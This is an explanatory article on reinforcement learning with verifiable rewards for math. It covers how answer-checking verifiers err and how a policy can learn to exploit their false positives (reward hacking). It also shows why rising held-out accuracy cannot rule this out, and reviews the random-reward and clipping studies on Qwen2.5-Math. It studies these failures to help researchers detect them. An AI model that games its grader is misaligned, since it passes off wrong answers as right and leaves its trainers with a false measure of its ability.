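# Why rising held-out math accuracy does not rule out learned verifier exploits

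## How a math training run is rewarded and how its progress is measured

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes a solution, the program compares the final answer with a stored one, and training makes responses like the successful ones more likely. Mathematics is the standard case because a competition problem usually has one short answer. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of errors in answer-checking programs, Gupta and Joshi (2026) trace the name RLVR to the training recipe of Tülu 3, an open language model, and credit the method's popularity to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025.

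The checking program can be wrong, and a model in training may learn to produce whatever the program wrongly accepts. Teams usually look for reassurance by also testing the model on problems kept out of training. If accuracy there rises along with the reward, many conclude that the model is learning mathematics rather than exploiting the checker's errors. Most of the evidence on whether that conclusion holds comes from small open models, above all the Qwen2.5-Math family, which Alibaba released in 2024. Results on those models may not carry over to larger ones.

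### One problem through the loop

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, print a typical problem: for how many integers n greater than 1 is 2^24 a perfect nth power? The condition holds exactly when n divides 24, and 24 has seven divisors above 1, so the reference answer is 7. (The problem belongs to a test set, but training problems look just like it.)

The model in training, called the policy, receives a problem and samples several complete responses, or rollouts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero, the version of the model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, produced 16 rollouts for each of 32 problems at every step, with up to 32,768 tokens (word fragments) per rollout. The instructions specify where the final answer goes, often inside a box command in the typesetting language LaTeX.

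The verifier then extracts the contents of the box, tests whether they are equivalent to the reference answer, and returns a reward of 1 or 0. A decent verifier treats 7 and 7.0 as the same number. The working does not affect this reward. R1-Zero's training also included a format reward, with equal weight, for enclosing the reasoning in the right tags.

A reward of 1 means little until the trainer knows how hard the problem was. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, handles this by scoring each rollout against the other rollouts to the same problem. For rollout i, with reward r_i, the advantage is

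A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the rewards in the group. Suppose the policy samples eight rollouts to the problem above and two of them box 7. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the two successes and lowers it for the other six. If all eight rollouts had succeeded, or all eight had failed, every reward would equal the mean and the group would teach the policy nothing.

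Dividing by the standard deviation gives larger advantages to problems on which the rollouts mostly agree, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as a bias. If only one rollout in eight succeeds, its advantage is +2.65. A rare success is therefore reinforced more strongly than a common one, regardless of what produced it.

GRPO also clips its updates. Once a token's probability has moved a set fraction from its value at sampling time, in the direction the advantage favours, the token stops contributing to the update. This limits how far one batch can move the policy. Researchers disagree about whether clipping can itself steer a policy when the rewards are random.

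Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so a policy that counts the divisors of 24 and one that guesses the right number receive the same credit. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the drawbacks of rewarding outcomes, since it may encourage "spurious solutions with incorrect processes but correct answers".

### Errors and exploits

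A verifier can err by accepting a wrong answer (a false positive) or rejecting a correct one (a false negative).

Suppose a careless equivalence test produces a false positive by passing any box that contains the reference answer, and one of the six failed rollouts above boxes "6 or 7". Three of the eight rewards are now 1, and all three accepted rollouts get an advantage of +1.29. GRPO reinforces the hedge as strongly as the two real solutions, and it reinforces those two less than before.

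A single accepted hedge is only a grading error, but it becomes a verifier exploit when the policy produces such answers more often because training rewarded them. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) formalizes this distinction. Training doesn't change which wrong answers a given verifier would accept, only how often the policy samples them. The expected reward depends only on how often the verifier accepts, so the training objective doesn't favour a correct answer over an accepted wrong one.

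Many grading errors never become exploits. Gupta and Joshi separate random errors, which occur regardless of the response, from systematic ones, which depend on some property of the response, such as its format. A policy can learn to trigger only systematic errors, and only if it already produces the triggering response often enough for the reward to reinforce it. One audit in their survey found a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more. A policy that miscounts by one on such a problem is rewarded for a wrong answer. But unless these near misses become more frequent, the flaw only adds a small amount of noise to the grading.

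### Why exact matching looked safe

Before 2025, the familiar danger came from a different kind of grader, the reward model, which is a neural network that rates responses. Many systems were trained on reward-model scores, including the one in *DeepSeekMath*. A reward model gives some bad responses high scores, and long training tends to push a policy toward those responses. DeepSeek documented a case while training R1 for helpfulness, in which the reward from its helpfulness model kept rising while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, fell.

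Rules seemed to avoid this problem. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which describes the model underneath R1, calls rule-based checking of boxed answers "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". A month later, *DeepSeek-R1* said the company had not used neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they are susceptible to reward hacking, which means raising a reward without doing the intended task. Cui and colleagues, whose method is known as PRIME, went furthest in February 2025, calling exact matches with the ground truth "unhackable rewards".

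An exact-match check seems harder to exploit than a reward model. A reward model has to score the whole written solution, and flawed working can be made to look good in many ways. An exact-match check only compares the final answer with the reference answer, so it seems the policy can earn the reward only by getting the answer right.

Later measurements partly support the preference for rules. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi collect, rule-based checkers for mathematics reach a precision of at least 0.99, meaning that at most one accepted answer in a hundred is wrong. They more often err by rejecting correct answers. On average they recognise only 86 to 93 percent of correct answers, and in an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5 percent were correct. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4 percent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while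 a language model in the same role accepted 33.6 percent of the wrong answers. But nearly all of these rates come from fixed collections of responses. A policy in training keeps changing what it submits, and Gupta and Joshi warn that such audits may understate how often it comes to produce wrong answers that earn reward.

### The two curves

A team running RLVR tracks two measures of progress. The first is training reward, the verifier's average verdict on the latest rollouts. Training produces this number automatically, but it is weak evidence of learning because it comes from the problems the policy trains on, sometimes more than once (R1-Zero went through its set 1.6 times). The reward also cannot reveal the verifier's own mistakes. Moya and colleagues proved a strong version of this. They showed that the full record of a run, including prompts, responses, verdicts and gradients but no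 outside information about correctness, has the same statistical distribution whether all the accepted answers are right or some are wrong, so no monitor that reads only the record can tell the two cases apart.

The team therefore tracks a second measure, held-out accuracy. Every so often, it runs a snapshot of the policy on a benchmark whose problems were kept out of training, and an evaluation grader marks the answers. That grader may be the training verifier or a separate program.

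Cui and colleagues plot training reward and benchmark accuracy side by side. In one of their runs, the only reward came from rule-based checks, with exact matching for mathematics and test cases for code. The policy was a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that they had first fine-tuned on worked solutions. Over 240 steps, the training reward rose, and so did accuracy on every benchmark, from 66.2 to 73.2 percent on MATH-500, from 30.1 to 47.0 on AMC and from 3.3 to 20.0 on AIME 2024. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gain there amounts to solving six problems instead of one.

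### The benchmarks and their noise

Four benchmarks are common in this literature. MATH-500 is a sample from MATH, a larger set of competition problems with five difficulty levels. AMC and AIME use problems from two American competitions for school students, the American Mathematics Competitions and the harder American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced the newer LiveMathBench in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*. They took its problems from recent contests and exams, including the Chinese national olympiad and the Putnam competition for undergraduates, to reduce the risk that models had seen them before. They also removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions to make guessing harder.

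| Benchmark | Problems | What one problem is worth |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.2 points |
| AMC | 40 or 83, depending on the version | 2.5 or 1.2 points |
| AIME, one year | 30 | 3.3 points |
| LiveMathBench, December 2024 | 119, each in English and Chinese | 0.8 points per language |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 1 point |

AMC test sets come in two sizes, which can mislead anyone comparing papers. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 problems from 2023. Wu and colleagues use 83, as does *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), which labels its set AMC23, a name often used for the 40-problem set.

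The standard score is pass@1, the chance that a single sampled response is correct. Since sampling is random, a policy can solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next, and on a small benchmark these differences do not average out. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points in pass@1, with the worst instability on AIME and AMC. When they re-tested a group of published 1.5-billion-parameter models on AIME 2024, the improvements reported in the original papers fell within the starting model's range of random variation.

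Sampling many responses to each problem and averaging their scores reduces the noise from random sampling. Hochlehnert and colleagues advise at least ten runs on the small problem sets. DeepSeek averaged over 64 responses per problem on AIME and 16 on MATH-500. But even 64 attempts at each of 30 problems don't measure how well the model would do on other problems.

A related score, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k responses is correct. If two of eight rollouts box the right answer, pass@1 is 25 percent and pass@4 is 79 percent. The gap matters when judging whether training gave a policy a new ability or made an existing one more reliable.

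### The inference from rising accuracy

R1-Zero made the inference persuasive. Over its training run, average pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, a gain too large to be explained by the choice of random seed.

The strongest version of the argument is that the policy must be getting better at mathematics when its reward and held-out accuracy rise together, and by this much. The policy never trained on the test problems, so the reward cannot have taught it their answers. To score on them, it has to produce an answer that matches a reference it has never seen, and a wrong answer fails an exact match. Tricks that depend on the training problems, such as memorising their answers, don't help on new ones. Tricks that depend on the checker can gain almost nothing, because the checker so rarely accepts a wrong answer. On this reasoning, a policy that was only gaming the checker should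 show what DeepSeek saw with its helpfulness model, where reward rose while performance on an independent test stayed flat or fell.

The policy may still have been trained on the test problems before reinforcement learning began. DeepSeek tried to rule this out too, by removing from its earlier training data any text that shared a run of ten words or symbols with a test question or its solution. This removed about six million texts in mathematics alone. DeepSeek also drew its reinforcement-learning problems only from competitions held before 2023. The company wrote that these measures ensure that its results "reflect genuine problem-solving capabilities rather than memorization of test data". R1-Zero also scored 88.1 percent on the 2024 Chinese olympiad, which took place after the cutoff date of the underlying model's data. DeepSeek conceded that its filter cannot catch paraphrased problems,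 and that benchmarks released before 2024 may therefore have leaked into the training data.

This argument works well when a policy only games the checker. It is much weaker when a policy both improves at mathematics and games the checker, because a benchmark score counts wrongly accepted answers along with correct ones.

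## What a rising score can be made of

A benchmark score depends on three quantities. Let a be the policy's true accuracy, FN the share of its correct answers that the grader rejects, and FP the share of its wrong answers that the grader accepts. Correct answers make up a fraction a of everything the policy submits, and 1 − FN of them pass. Wrong answers make up the other 1 − a, and FP of them pass. The score, or measured accuracy, is the sum:

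score = a(1 − FN) + (1 − a)FP

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives this equation for language models that grade other models' answers, and warns that reported improvements may reflect grading errors. The equation also holds for a rule-based program or any other grader that marks each answer right or wrong.

FN and FP depend on both the grader's code and what the policy submits, so they, like a, can change during training.

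### A worked example

Take an invented run in which the team marks its benchmark with the training verifier.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy (a) | 40% | 55% |
| Correct answers rejected (FN) | 10% | 4% |
| Wrong answers accepted (FP) | 1% | 20% |
| Measured accuracy | 36.6% | 61.8% |
| Wrong answers among those accepted | 1.6% | 14.6% |

The 25.2-point rise can be broken down by changing one quantity at a time. Raising *a* to 55 percent adds 13.35 points, bringing the score to 49.95, because the policy solves more problems. Lowering FN to 4 percent adds 3.3 points, because the policy now writes its correct answers in a form the grader accepts. Raising FP to 20 percent adds the last 8.55 points, all for wrong answers.

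The split depends on the order of the changes. In reverse order, false positives account for 11.4 points, format for 2.4 and solving for 11.4. Neither order is the right one, so any such split is rough, but false positives account for at least a third of the gain in both.

The last row of the table is the wrong-but-rewarded share, the fraction of accepted answers that are wrong. It grows about ninefold, to roughly one in seven. Wrong answers make up a larger share of the net increase in accepted answers. Accepted wrong answers rose from 0.6 to 9 percent of all submissions, which accounts for 8.4 of the 25.2 points of that increase, or exactly a third.

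In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tracked a similar quantity outside mathematics, in runs where a language model scored each response against written criteria. With a weak grader on medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that were credited wrongly rose from 39 to 65 percent.

A perfect grader would score the invented policy at 40 percent before training and 55 percent after, so the team would still find a 15-point improvement if it re-marked every benchmark answer by hand. But the team would be wrong to treat any real improvement as proof that the policy was not gaming the verifier.

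The wrong-but-rewarded share can rise even when training has not changed the mix of accepted answers on any single problem, as Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) note in *Wrong the Same Way*. Suppose the verifier accepts 90 percent of the answers to an easy problem, all of them correct, and 10 percent of the answers to a hard one, and half of those accepted on the hard problem are wrong. The pooled share is 5 percent. If training lifts acceptance to 100 percent on both problems and leaves each mix alone, the pooled share becomes 25 percent, because the hard problem now supplies half of the accepted answers. A rising share therefore doesn't prove that the policy has come to favour wrong answers over right ones.

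### One score cannot identify its causes

The score equation has three unknowns, and a benchmark run measures only the score. A score of 61.8 percent fits the invented policy above. With FN still at 4 percent, it also fits a policy with a true accuracy of 63.6 percent and an FP of only 2 percent, for which nearly the whole gain is real. It also fits a policy whose true accuracy stayed at 40 percent, if the grader now accepts 39 percent of its wrong answers. A larger benchmark would measure the score more precisely but wouldn't distinguish among these policies.

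The training reward doesn't settle the matter either. Besides the result about the training record described above, Moya and colleagues proved that a monitor cannot guarantee, from that record alone, to label any particular accepted answer correctly, even if it knows that some accepted answers are wrong.

Li and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to multiply single digits, a case small enough to check exactly. Their verifier wrongly accepted one string on every problem and other strings on only one problem each. They compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors, one by rejecting the shared string and the other by rejecting the single-problem strings. After training, the verifier accepted at least 97.3 percent of answers in both cases, but true accuracy differed between them by 8 points at one learning rate and by 38 at a higher one.

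What can separate the explanations is outside information about correctness. If people label a sample of answers, the team can estimate FN and FP and solve the equation for a:

a = (score − FP) / (1 − FN − FP)

This correction comes from Rogan and Gladen's 1978 work on imperfect diagnostic tests. For the invented policy, it gives (0.618 − 0.20) / 0.76 = 0.55, which is the true accuracy. The labelled answers used to estimate the error rates have to come from the trained policy. With the error rates from before training, the same formula gives 68.3 percent, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 61.8 percent.

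*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this problem when comparing two different models. The
 finding is relevant here because a policy before and after training is in effect two models. The denominator of the formula, 1 − FN − FP, measures how well a grader separates right answers from wrong ones. For one language-model judge marking biology questions, it was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. In that case study, using the same error rates to correct both models' scores gave high confidence that the less accurate model was better.

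### The four premises

The argument from a rising held-out curve to "the policy is learning mathematics and not gaming the checker" needs four things to be true:

1. The evaluation grader does not share the verifier's flaw.
2. The held-out problems give the policy both the opportunity and the need to use the exploit.
3. Using the exploit costs true accuracy.
4. The rise comes from learning, and not from recall of leaked problems, from better formatting, or from elicitation, which means making an ability the model already had appear more often.

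If the evaluation grader does share the flaw, the exploit raises training reward and held-out accuracy together, and the two curves look just as they would in a run without the exploit. This is a practical concern because the same verifiers are commonly used for both training and evaluation, as Xin (2026) points out in *Where the Verifier Fails*. The off-by-one checker mentioned earlier comes from Xin's audit. It allows a relative error of one part in ten thousand, so it accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000. Xin tested it on 1,287 answers that were each wrong by one. It accepted all 206 with a reference answer of 10,000 or more and rejected the rest, while three other checkers rejected all 1,287.

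If a policy learned to produce such near misses, a team that used this checker for both training and evaluation would count them as correct in both the reward and the held-out accuracy. If the team trained with this checker but evaluated with any of the other three, it would see the reward rise faster than held-out accuracy. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend that papers report the evaluation grader separately from the verifier. A different program may still miss the exploit, however, because it may extract answers by the same faulty rule.

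An exploit can also fail to work on the held-out problems. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so even the flawed checker rejects off-by-one answers there. A policy could earn reward for near misses on training problems with large answers without the exploit showing up in its AIME results. Its training reward would climb faster than its AIME score, but the same gap appears when the policy memorises training problems or when the benchmark is harder than the training set.

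False positives can only come from problems the policy gets wrong, so their effect on the score depends on how many it gets wrong. If the verifier accepts 20 percent of wrong answers (an FP of 20 percent), false positives add one point to the score of a policy that solves 95 percent of a benchmark, and 16 points if it solves 20 percent. A policy also gains little from using a shortcut on problems it can already solve, so FP itself may stay low on an easy benchmark. Held-out accuracy on such a benchmark can therefore show little sign of exploitation while the policy exploits the verifier on the hardest training problems.

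The best-known failures fit the premise that exploiting a verifier lowers true accuracy. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi distinguish a plateau, where true performance stalls while the reward rises, from divergence, where true performance falls. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) saw divergence in mathematics with a verifier they had fine-tuned to recognise correct answers. Around iteration 450, the verifier's reward stopped tracking GPT-4o's scores for the same responses, and benchmark accuracy dropped, so a team monitoring held-out accuracy would have caught the failure.

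But an exploit need not displace correct answers. On a problem that the policy can't solve, the exploit replaces a rejected wrong answer with an accepted one, so true accuracy doesn't change. Meanwhile, the policy can keep improving on other problems. Let p be the share of answers that the verifier accepts, and q the share of those accepted answers that are wrong. Accepted correct answers then make up p(1 − q) of all answers, and they become rarer only if 1 − q shrinks by a larger factor than p grows. In the invented run, p grows by 69 percent and 1 − q shrinks by 13 percent, so accepted correct answers become 47 percent more common.

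Moya and colleagues derived this condition for a verifier that never rejects a correct answer, and simulated it in a simple decision problem without a language model. When 10 percent of accepted answers were wrong at the start, reward and true accuracy both rose. At 50 percent, true accuracy fell throughout. At 30 percent, it rose and then fell, so stopping that run early would have shown only improvement.

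The premise about learning is separate from the other three because a score can rise for uninteresting reasons without any exploit. Recall and elicitation raise true accuracy, so improving the grader won't expose them. Recall should raise scores on old benchmarks but not on new problems. If training only elicits existing ability, pass@1 should rise while pass@k at large k hardly changes. Some of these effects don't require a meaningful reward. In one study, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when it was rewarded at random.

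Better formatting raises the score by reducing FN, so it can add at most a × FN. For the invented policy before training, that limit is 4 points, but it is far higher with a grader that misses most correct answers. The blog post *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) describes an extreme case. It compares MATH-500 scores for Qwen3-8B before and after distillation (not reinforcement learning) that taught the model to write shorter solutions. A scorer that looked only for a line starting with "Answer:" gave 18.6 percent before and 85.0 percent after. A scorer that could also read boxed answers and recognise equivalent expressions gave 96.4 percent before and 93.0 percent after. The original model usually boxed its answers, while the distilled one more often wrote the line that the first scorer required. When formatting drives the rise, the score climbs under a strict grader but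 stays nearly flat under a tolerant one.

### What the curve is still worth

Scores can also rise through real gains with no visible exploit, so a rising curve alone is not a sign of gaming. Huang and colleagues report such gains from training Qwen2.5-7B with a rule-based verifier, which raised its average over six mathematics benchmarks from 41.0 to 55.0 percent. When a small language model rechecked the answers that the rules rejected, the average reached 57.3 percent, and they found no evidence of reward hacking in that run either.

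A verifier with many false positives doesn't necessarily teach a model to exploit it. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested this on code with three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Zhang rewarded one group of runs for passing a benchmark's original, lenient tests and the other for passing a much larger set. In the main model family, the lenient tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. But on held-out tasks, which Zhang graded with the larger set for both groups, the two finished 0.20 points apart, and both improved on the starting model. The false-positive rate did not grow during training in any of the three families. The models kept making errors they had made before training, which the lenient tests continued to accept.

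How much a rising curve should reassure a team depends on how often accuracy would also rise if the policy were exploiting the verifier. Suppose the team starts with a 20 percent suspicion of an exploit, and held-out accuracy rises in 90 percent of runs without one. If accuracy rose in only 10 percent of runs with an exploit, seeing a rise would reduce the suspicion to about 3 percent. If it rose in 60 percent of them, the suspicion would fall only to about 14 percent. If the evaluation grader shared the verifier's flaw, the exploit would itself raise the score, so accuracy might rise as often in runs with an exploit as in runs without one, and the suspicion would stay at 20 percent.

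## Gains from random and wrong rewards on Qwen2.5-Math

Training a policy with a reward that doesn't favor correct answers can test the fourth premise, that the rise comes from learning. If held-out accuracy stays flat, the gains in ordinary runs probably come from rewarding correct answers. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Spurious Rewards*, and accuracy on MATH-500 rose by more than 20 points.

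### Five rewards for the same model

The team trained the model with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a public collection of math problems. Each step used 64 problems, with 16 rollouts per problem. The runs differed mainly in the reward rule. The model scored 49.4 percent on MATH-500 before training, and after 300 steps its score had risen under every rule.

| Reward | A rollout earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 | Final accuracy |
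|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | its answer is correct | 29.1 points | 78.5% |
| Majority vote | it matches the starting model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 | 76.5% |
| Incorrect labels | it matches a majority answer that is wrong | 24.1 | 73.5% |
| Random | a fair coin comes up heads | 21.4 | 70.8% |
| Format | it contains a non-empty box | 13.8 | 63.2% |

Researchers call rewards like the coin flip and the incorrect labels spurious because they are weakly, negatively or not at all correlated with correctness. For the incorrect labels, the team kept only training problems on which the majority answer was wrong and rewarded that answer, so correct solutions received no reward.

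With coin-flip rewards, the model solved 107 more of the 500 problems, too large a gain to be sampling noise in the evaluation. This gain came more slowly than the others, most of which appeared within 50 steps. Accuracy also ended roughly 15 to 20 points higher when each rollout had a 70, 30 or even 0.1 percent chance of a reward, but it didn't change when the chance was zero. At 0.1 percent, only about one of the 64 groups in a step contains any reward, and the rest provide no learning signal.

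Results on the harder benchmarks were more mixed. On AIME 2024, where ten points is three problems, true labels added 15.3 points, the format reward 10.3, and the random and incorrect rewards 10.2 each. On AIME 2025, which postdates every model in the study, true labels had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, or little more than one problem at best. Shao and colleagues suspect that the newer problems are further from what the model learned in pretraining, so spurious rewards have less existing knowledge to elicit. The same pattern would also appear if the older test problems had leaked into the training data.

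The team then tried the same rewards on eight more models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved under every reward except the random one. OLMo2, whose training data is public, gained substantially only from true labels. Llama 3 models mostly stayed flat or got worse under spurious rewards. Since the algorithm and the rewards were the same throughout, the explanation must involve something Qwen2.5-Math had before this training began.

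### Python that never runs

Shao and colleagues found a possible explanation for these gains in the model's solutions. Asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), Qwen2.5-Math-7B writes a short Python script, then writes the script's output itself, 10.816653826391969, and answers 3√13. It had no interpreter to run the script, yet the number is correct to 14 decimal places. The researchers call this habit code reasoning and suspect that the model saw many similar solutions in pretraining.

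Before training, 65.0 percent of the model's answers on MATH-500 contained Python. Those answers were right 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for answers in words alone. (The first version of the paper also gives 35.0 and 29 percent for answers without code, but only 28.0 is consistent with the overall accuracy of 49.4 percent.) The model can therefore improve without learning any new mathematics, by using Python more often.

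Under the majority-vote, format and incorrect-label rewards, the share of answers with code jumped to around 90 percent within 15 steps. Under random rewards, it rose more gradually and reached 95.6 percent. Under true labels, it rose sharply at first, then fell as the model got better at solving problems in words. Shao and colleagues take that fall as a sign that the model learns something from true labels that it does not learn from the other rewards.

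Averaged across the rewards, 58.3 percent of the gain in correct answers came from problems that the model first attempted in words and later in code. Another 21.4 percent came from problems that it attempted in words both times, so switching to code does not explain the whole gain.

Switching from words to code accounted for even more of the gain in the random-reward run. By step 150, accuracy had reached 65.0 percent, a net gain of 78 problems. The model had switched to code on 142 problems, and its correct answers on those rose from 34 to 98, which accounts for 64 of the 78. On the 268 problems it attempted in code both before and after, correct answers fell slightly, from 164 to 155, so random rewards had not made the model better at using code.

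A correlation between code and accuracy could still be a coincidence of training, so the researchers tested the effect of code directly by making every response begin with a sentence announcing a solution in Python. Without any training, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15 points, from 49.4 to 64.4 percent. The same opening lowered the score of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B by 19.4 points and that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6. Code reasoning therefore works better for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, presumably because of what its pretraining contained, but not for models in general.

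Rewarding any response that contained the word "python" led the model to use code in over 99 percent of its answers after 20 steps, and the Qwen2.5-Math models gained at least as much as they had from the forced opening.

Suppressing code gave mixed results. When only responses without Python could earn the format reward, it stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B. But the incorrect-label reward with the same restriction raised MATH-500 accuracy as much as before, though it helped less on AMC and AIME. Some habit other than writing code must therefore have contributed. One possibility is repetition, since Qwen2.5-Math tends to loop, and a reward just for avoiding repeated strings also raised its accuracy.

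Shao and colleagues offer two guesses about why wrong labels work so well. The first is that many wrong labels are close to the true answer, so matching them may take mostly sound reasoning. The second is that a rollout can match a label only if it finishes and presents an answer, so a wrong label also acts as a format reward. But the format reward alone gained 10 points less than the incorrect labels, so the second guess can't explain the whole gain.

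### How clipping could turn noise into a direction

These findings explain why more code means more correct answers, but not why rewarding answers by coin flip leads to more code. The increase cannot be explained by the coin often rewarding right answers simply because the model is often right. GRPO scores each rollout relative to its group, so if most of the rewarded rollouts are correct, most of the penalised ones are too, and the two effects cancel.

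A random reward has the same distribution for every rollout, so the advantage averages zero whatever the rollout contains. The expected update is therefore zero too, at least before clipping. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping makes it nonzero.

GRPO makes several updates on each batch. In these runs, a batch held 1,024 rollouts, and the trainer worked through it in eight updates of 128. Let R be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. R equals 1 at the first update and can drift during the other seven. With a clip range of 0.2, the rule works as follows:

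| Ratio R | Rollouts with positive advantage | Rollouts with negative advantage | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | raise the probability | no effect | up |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | raise it | lower it | none |
| Above 1.2 | no effect | lower it | down |

The updates from random rewards therefore cancel out as long as the token's probability stays near its old value. Once the probability moves too far, clipping removes the updates that would move it further away, and the remaining updates move it back.

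The clipping limits depend on the token's starting probability. A token with probability 0.85 has an upper limit of 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never pushes it downward. If it falls below its lower limit of 0.68, the average push is upward. A token with probability 0.02 has limits of 0.016 and 0.024, and if it rises above 0.024, the average push is downward. Likely tokens can therefore keep probability they gain by chance, while unlikely tokens are pushed back down on average. Over many batches, the policy should concentrate on what it already tended to write, which for Qwen2.5-Math includes Python.

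Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* quotes researchers who had earlier seen a similar effect in training with correct rewards. They found that clipping made likely tokens easier to reinforce than unlikely ones, and that some groups of responses became nearly identical.

The account also explains why other models don't benefit. A fine-tuned version of OLMo2-7B writes Python in 98 percent of its answers. Only 21 percent of those answers are right, compared with 40 percent of the ones it writes in words, so strengthening its Python habit can't help. Llama models and the base OLMo2-7B write no code, so clipping has no such habit to strengthen.

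A weakness of this example, though, is that the token at 0.85 gets its upward push only after its probability drops below 0.68, which has to happen within eight small updates. If drops that large are rare, clipping will seldom have any effect.

### Runs without clipping

Shao and colleagues checked their account by removing clipping in three ways. They deleted the rule from the training code, enlarged the mini-batch, or shrank the batch. The last two changes gave each batch a single update, so R was always 1 and the rule never applied.

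With clipping, random rewards raised accuracy consistently across seeds. Without it, accuracy did not improve meaningfully on average. The average token probability and the share of answers with code also rose only with clipping. But the single-update runs made one-eighth as many updates, so they may have stayed flat for lack of training. In the runs where the clipping rule was simply deleted, results varied greatly across seeds and some runs ended at high accuracy, so clipping was evidently not necessary for a large gain.

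In the original June 2025 paper, Shao and colleagues called the clipping account a conjecture and left the exact mechanism to future work. They present the account as their explanation in the February 2026 revision, by which time it had been directly challenged.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on the same data and with the same main settings. Clipping affected at most 0.2 percent of tokens. Several independent runs with clipping declined, while runs without it often improved, nearly the opposite of what the clipping account predicts.

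They also derived a bound on the effect of clipping. For settings like theirs, the unclipped part of the update is typically at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This is weaker evidence than it looks, and weaker than the runs themselves. Under random rewards, the large part has no consistent direction and tends to cancel over many updates, whereas a small correction that always points the same way adds up.

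Chen and colleagues do agree that clipping concentrates the policy. They measured its entropy, which is lower when the policy puts most of its probability on fewer responses. Entropy fell in runs with clipping and rose in runs without it, but accuracy could improve in both. Concentrating on familiar responses helps only if those responses tend to be right. When they trained the same model with clipping on harder problems from past AIME contests, accuracy fluctuated for 20 passes through the data without meaningful improvement.

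In 2025, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues suspected that the training algorithm played a broader role, and compared four algorithms on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. RLOO and REBEL don't use clipping and stay close to the theoretical gradient, which is zero for random rewards. They raised accuracy under correct rewards but left it flat under random ones. GRPO and its predecessor PPO, which both use clipping, changed accuracy considerably under random rewards. GRPO improved the model with one random seed and made it worse with another.

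Oertell and colleagues ran a test without a language model, using a choice between two options with the same average reward. A basic policy-gradient method developed no preference, but GRPO drifted towards whichever option had been more likely at the start. Shao and colleagues predicted that direction, but the disagreement between seeds is closer to what Chen and colleagues saw.

Oertell and colleagues attribute the unexpected changes to shortcuts such as clipping and normalisation. Normalisation is an unlikely cause here, because Chen and colleagues prove that when a fair coin flip sets the rewards, the advantages remain symmetric around zero after division by the standard deviation. Chen and colleagues also read Oertell and colleagues as attributing the changes to evaluation artefacts. That explanation is plausible, because the model's score depends so heavily on the prompt.

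Together, the experiments suggest that clipping can push a policy towards what it already does most often, but is neither necessary nor sufficient for a gain. Even without clipping, a policy can change on average when its average update is zero. Chen and colleagues find that, for a policy with two options, random rewards tend to concentrate it further if the likelier option starts with a probability below about 82 percent, and to spread it out if that probability starts higher. Individual runs also drift randomly, and one that drifts towards writing more code will score better.

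### Which models can benefit

Chen and colleagues propose that what matters is how often the model is already right. Their reward-misalignment model measures how much credit a coin flip takes away from correct answers. Take a group of G rollouts, n of them correct, and subtract the group's average reward from each reward. The sum over the correct rollouts is the credit that correct answers receive. An accurate verifier gives them n(1 − n/G). The damage from random rewards is the shortfall from that figure, and for a fair coin it has

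mean = n(G − n)/G and variance = n(G − n)/(4G)

With 16 rollouts, the average damage falls from 4 when 8 are correct to 1.75 when 14 are correct, and the variance falls from 1 to 0.44. A model that is usually right therefore loses less credit, and the loss varies less. For such a model, unrewarded correct answers also matter more than rewarded wrong ones. This fits the training curves, which were smoother for models that started near 70 percent accuracy than for those that started near 50. Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models are more likely to improve.

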